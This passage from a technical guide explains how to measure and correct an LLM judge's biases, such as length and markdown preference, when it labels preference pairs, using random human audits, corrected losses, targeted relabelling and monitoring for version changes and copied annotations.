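where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They prove that this factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For example, take a judge that is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a model that is right on 85%, with independent mistakes. The factor is then only 1.29. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

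The judge does better than that in the example because the router has selected pairs on which the judge agrees with people 92% of the time. On the uncertain pairs, the judge is right 60% of the time. If people split evenly between longer and shorter answers on those pairs and the judge erred equally in both directions, ρ would be 0.2 and the factor would be 1.04. The judge therefore saves many labels when measuring opinion on easy pairs but almost none on hard ones.

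Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement doesn't rule out a large bias. A judge that agrees with people 92% of the time can misstate an average by up to 8 points in either direction. In the example, it overstated the preference for longer answers by 6 points. If the judge rates one chatbot 8 points too high and another 8 points too low, it can rank the first above the second even when people prefer the second by 15 points.

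### A correct average with wrong labels underneath

After the project corrects the 28 mistakes from the audit, about 532 remain in the training data, and most of them still favour the longer answer. The estimate is accurate because each mistake found represents 19 undetected ones, but it doesn't show which of the remaining labels are wrong.

The corrected values can't serve as labels for individual pairs either. If 1 means that people prefer the longer answer and the judge picks that answer, an unaudited pair keeps the value 1, while an audited pair on which the judge was wrong gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19.

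A project can apply the correction to the training loss instead. For each pair, it starts with the loss on the judge's label and adds S/π times the difference between the loss on the human label and the loss on the judge's label. On average, the result equals the loss with human labels on every pair. Zrnic and Candès prove results for convex losses, which include the Bradley-Terry loss for a linear reward model on fixed embeddings but not the loss for training an entire language model. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to losses that compare several data points at a time.

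The corrected loss can be very noisy. If the reward model gives the judge's label a probability of 0.9, the gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.1 for an ordinary accepted pair and 19.9 for an audited mistake, about 200 times as large. With only 28 audited mistakes, the model could fit their peculiarities.

Using the audit to find a group of mistakes with a common cause is usually more practical. Suppose 18 of the 28 mistakes are among the 40 audited pairs in which the chosen answer is over three times as long as the other. The accepted pairs include 800 of this kind, and the judge is probably wrong on about 360 of them. If people are right 90% of the time, having them label all 800 would leave about 80 mistakes. The project would gain 280 correct labels for $1,600, or less than $6 each, compared with the $13 budgeted for each correct label gained by sending uncertain pairs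 to people.

A team that compares many groups will tend to find one that looks bad by chance, so it should confirm the error rate on a fresh random sample of that group before paying for all 800 labels. Targeted checks such as those in *CoAct* can help find candidate groups, but the error rates they find don't apply to the accepted pairs as a whole.

Some biases are easier to prevent than to correct. *Judging the Judges* recommends removing formatting differences before the judge sees the answers. This would also remove people's preference for markdown from the data, so it only makes sense if the project doesn't want the reward model to learn about formatting.

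### What to monitor

A project should track errors by topic, because a judge's biases can vary between topics. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o's markdown bias averaged only 10 points, but the model favoured markdown by 40 points on factual questions and prose by 45 points in creative writing. Each topic's figure comes from just ten questions, with the answers shown in both orders, so the exact sizes are uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that allows for such differences by treating parts of the data separately.

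Rare languages need a higher audit rate. If 210 of the 7,000 accepted pairs are in Polish, a 5% audit will include about ten of them, and even with a 30% error rate, only about three of those would be mistakes. Raising the audit rate π to 50% for Polish would give about 105 labels. The overall estimate stays unbiased as long as the project records the new π and uses it in the formula.

The project should also calculate the judge's error rate separately for each annotator group whose views matter, such as specialists and the public. Cai and colleagues found that a single calibration to human preference failed for some subgroups.

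The direction of the judge's errors matters as much as their number. In the worked example, the judge was wrong on 25 of the 245 audited pairs where it chose the longer answer (10%) and on 3 of the 105 where it chose the shorter one (3%). Similar counts for markdown, position and refusals would reveal other biases.

Annotators who use LLMs can make a biased judge look accurate. If 30% of the audit labels are copied from a chatbot that always gives the judge's answer, the measured error rate falls from 8% to 5.6%, and the correction shrinks with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses a similar problem. A model supplied the reference labels for 39 of its 54 test cases, so its agreement figures partly measure agreement with a model. To help detect copying, a project can add pairs to the audit on which experts have already found the judge wrong. Annotators who repeatedly make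 the judge's mistakes on these pairs may be copying, though they may also share its bias. If the project allows LLM tools, it should record who used which one.

Finally, a model update can change the judge even if the project's code stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, the model names used for GPT-4o and Gemini could refer to different versions over time. A project should request a fixed version where the provider offers one and store the version with every label. Pairwise verdicts can shift when the judge changes, though *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) suggests they may be less sensitive to the change than scores for single answers.

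The project can test an update to the judge by running the new version on the 350 audited pairs. If 17 verdicts change from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, the error rate has risen by 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing two separate audits of 350 pairs each would give a standard error of about 2.3 points and could easily miss the change. Reusing the old pairs requires only new judge calls, but it can't detect new kinds of mistake on new kinds of prompt, so the random audit has to continue.
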